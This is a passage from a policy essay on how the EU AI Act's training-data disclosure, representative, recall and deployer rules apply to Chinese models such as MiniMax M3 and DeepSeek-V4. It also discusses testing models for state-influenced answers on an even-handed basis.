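OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) describes new standards and enforcement by the China Advertising Association and platforms such as Xiaohongshu. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reported in May that China's internet regulator had then included data poisoning in a four-month campaign against AI abuses.

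This is sensible consumer protection, but the same rules can also protect the government's version of events. *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) describes draft rules on human-like chatbots, in which a single provision would require developers to use datasets that conform to core socialist values and to prevent data poisoning. A regulator who reads the two duties together could treat a banned newspaper's articles as contamination, much like the advertisements for the wristband.

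### What Chinese developers have disclosed in Europe

On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab could find a public summary of training data from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By early December, it also listed summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. MiniMax's M3 and Tencent's Hy3 each got C+ for transparency and C for usefulness, slightly better overall than GPT-6 Astra. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro got C for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 got D+ for both.

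The threat of fines, which began on 2 August, may explain some of the new summaries. Others may have existed earlier, since the Lab complained in August that summaries were very hard to find. MiniMax also had a commercial reason. Its *Terms & Policy* says the company publishes its summary to support customers who want to deploy its models in the EU. A European business that fears legal trouble may choose another supplier, which could matter to a Chinese developer sooner than a fine would.

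The Lab's December lists still contain nothing from two large developers, Alibaba and Moonshot, even among the models it thinks need a summary. Yet in August the Lab had pointed to reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was comparable with the larger American models.

MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) shows how little such a document can reveal about state influence. The summary was due by the time the model went on the EU market, but it is dated 22 July, seven weeks later. It says the training data "includes text from Common Crawl", without giving a date, and that the crawled sites include "region-specific portals". OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra contains both phrases. Since two companies under such different governments can give the same answer, readers cannot use it to judge either government's influence.

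The EU form has a field for how the developer removes content that is illegal under EU law. MiniMax replies that it removes content "violating relevant laws", without saying whose. If the company prepared one dataset for China and Europe, it could have removed criticism of the Chinese Communist Party and still have answered truthfully. No public evidence shows whether it did.

Outsiders can check a few things without seeing the data. Website owners can search their server logs for MiniMax's crawler, which the summary names, and readers can check the summary for contradictions. For example, its overview lists no audio in M3's training data, but a later field includes audio in the synthetic training data, which may be a slip. The memorisation test that Waight and colleagues used could also show whether M3 has memorised state media phrases. But a positive result wouldn't contradict the summary,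 because "region-specific portals" is broad enough to include state media.

A false statement in a summary would at least give the European Commission something to act on. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the AI Office can request access to a model, including its source code, and that developers who refuse face fines. But inspecting a dataset held in Shanghai would be much harder without cooperation from the company and perhaps the Chinese government.

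### The EU's reach over foreign developers

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count offering a model for download or through a web chatbot as placing it on the market, even if the model is free, provided the developer does so in the course of a commercial activity.

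Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a developer outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative verifies that the developer has drawn up the required documents, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The provider named in MiniMax's summary, Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., uses a firm called Prighter GmbH as its representative. American developers also appoint representatives. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names one in Tallinn.

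A representative gives regulators a contact and possibly an early warning, but not the training data, because the representative knows only what its client chooses to send. European data protection law has a similar requirement, which *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) describes as an important enforcement tool. The article finds that DeepSeek was slow to accommodate European regulators but eventually took meaningful steps.

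Developers of free and open-source models don't have to appoint a representative or prepare technical documentation for the authorities, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission accepts that releasing a model openly doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data, so it is odd that these developers are exempt from the confidential documentation, in which they would have to describe how they detect unsuitable sources.

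The exemption depends partly on computing power, because the Commission presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek (2026) states that DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates 49 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's model card gives no token count, so readers can't work out from it which rules apply. It divides the pre-training data into "public" and "licensed" data without naming any source. MiniMax's M3 probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, regardless of computing power. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that commercial users need MiniMax's permission, and the Commission excludes licences with such restrictions.

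Responsibility can also pass to a company that knows little about the model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its terms, a European company that builds the model into a product there becomes the provider. It must then provide a summary of training data it has never seen. A company that only modifies a model normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Even then, it must document only the data it added, so the original sources stay undocumented if the first developer never disclosed them.

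### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That could work for a chatbot on the developer's own servers. But DeepSeek released V4's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. Even if DeepSeek deleted its download page, existing copies would keep working.

In *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, NVIDIA offers the model for commercial use while stating that it neither owns nor developed the model. A European regulator would have to deal with every such distributor separately and couldn't find all the private copies.

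The problem is more manageable with large models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 1.6 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Most people who use it therefore depend on a company with a data centre, and regulators can reach many of those companies. Smaller models are harder to control, though they may also have fewer users who rely on them for news.

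### Deployers, public buyers and bans

The companies that put a foreign model into a product can be easier for regulators to reach than its developer. They also control the model's instructions, its web search and any further training. Microsoft retrained DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and released the result as MAI-DS-R1, which answers questions that the original had blocked. A company can therefore correct some of a model's behaviour without knowing its original training data.

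The law could require deployers to test a chatbot's answers in every language they offer and to disclose the underlying model. The Chinese standard already recommends this disclosure. Both duties should apply only to products that answer the public's questions about news or politics, since a firm that uses DeepSeek to sort invoices has no reason to test the model's answers about Taiwan.

Testing would be a modest burden for one company. If it asked a model 500 questions in each of three languages and people checked a tenth of the answers, at five minutes each, the checking would take 12.5 hours. A thousand companies using the same model would spend 12,500 hours on nearly identical work. A regulator could prevent most of this duplication by publishing test results for popular models, so each company would only have to test its own changes. But small firms would still find it hard to fix a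 failure, and some would probably switch to a more expensive model.

Governments can also require good test results from the AI models they buy, which doesn't take access to anyone's training data. This reduces the number of bidders and may raise prices, and it protects only the people who use public services. Purchasing rules can also become industrial policy. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models echoed inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as American ones, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The finding is useful evidence, but when NIST, the centre's parent agency, announced the evaluation, the commerce secretary used it to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A European buyer might reasonably ask whether that warning also applies to American models.

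Market exclusion is the strictest measure. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025, and *DeepSeek One Year Later* reports that the ban was still in force a year later. A ban can reduce casual use and pressure a developer, but it doesn't remove downloaded weights. Digital Watch reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the American evaluation. Exclusion also deprives users of cheap, capable models and could stop researchers from studying them. China has this power too, since Article 20 of its Interim Measures lets officials act against foreign services that break its rules. Democracies that ban models for their political answers would find it harder to object to China doing the same.

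### The same rule for every government

Chinese officials could fairly reply that other governments shape answers as well. The US government attaches "ideological neutrality" terms to the models it buys, and the EU bans RT. American models also give more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese, without any order from Beijing. Secrecy isn't specific to Chinese developers either, as the AI Accountability Lab gives Microsoft's Phi-4 lower transparency grades than DeepSeek-V4.

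State involvement isn't a good test either. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs provides a language model called PLLuM, whose summary earned a B+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, better grades than those of any Chinese or large American chatbot developer on the Lab's list.

The systems are not equivalent, although the objection is right about nationality. An American company that dislikes the government's purchasing terms can give up the contract and keep serving the public, while a Chinese company that ignores the Interim Measures can lose permission to operate. RT France could also challenge its ban before independent judges, whereas the Interim Measures give an excluded newspaper no right of appeal.

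An even-handed rule would therefore require every developer to disclose any law, order or contract through which a government restricts its training data or its answers. DeepSeek would cite the Interim Measures, an American supplier would cite its federal contract terms, and Mistral would cite the ban on RT. Outsiders could check much of this without access to the data, because most such rules are public, though secret orders would remain a problem in every country.

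Regulators would also ask every model the same questions, including some that embarrass its developer's government. People from several countries should write the questions, since a test made only in Brussels or Washington would miss some issues. Regulators would check whether the answers are accurate and whether they differ between languages.

Chinese developers would probably fail the test more often on questions about China, but they could comply by releasing a separate export version. The Interim Measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so they don't appear to require the same restrictions in a version offered only abroad, though other Chinese laws might. Retraining a model from scratch would be expensive, but adjusting its answers, as Microsoft did with R1, would cost far less. A European regulator could then hold Chinese and American models to the same test, even if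 that meant accepting a Chinese export version and rejecting an American model.
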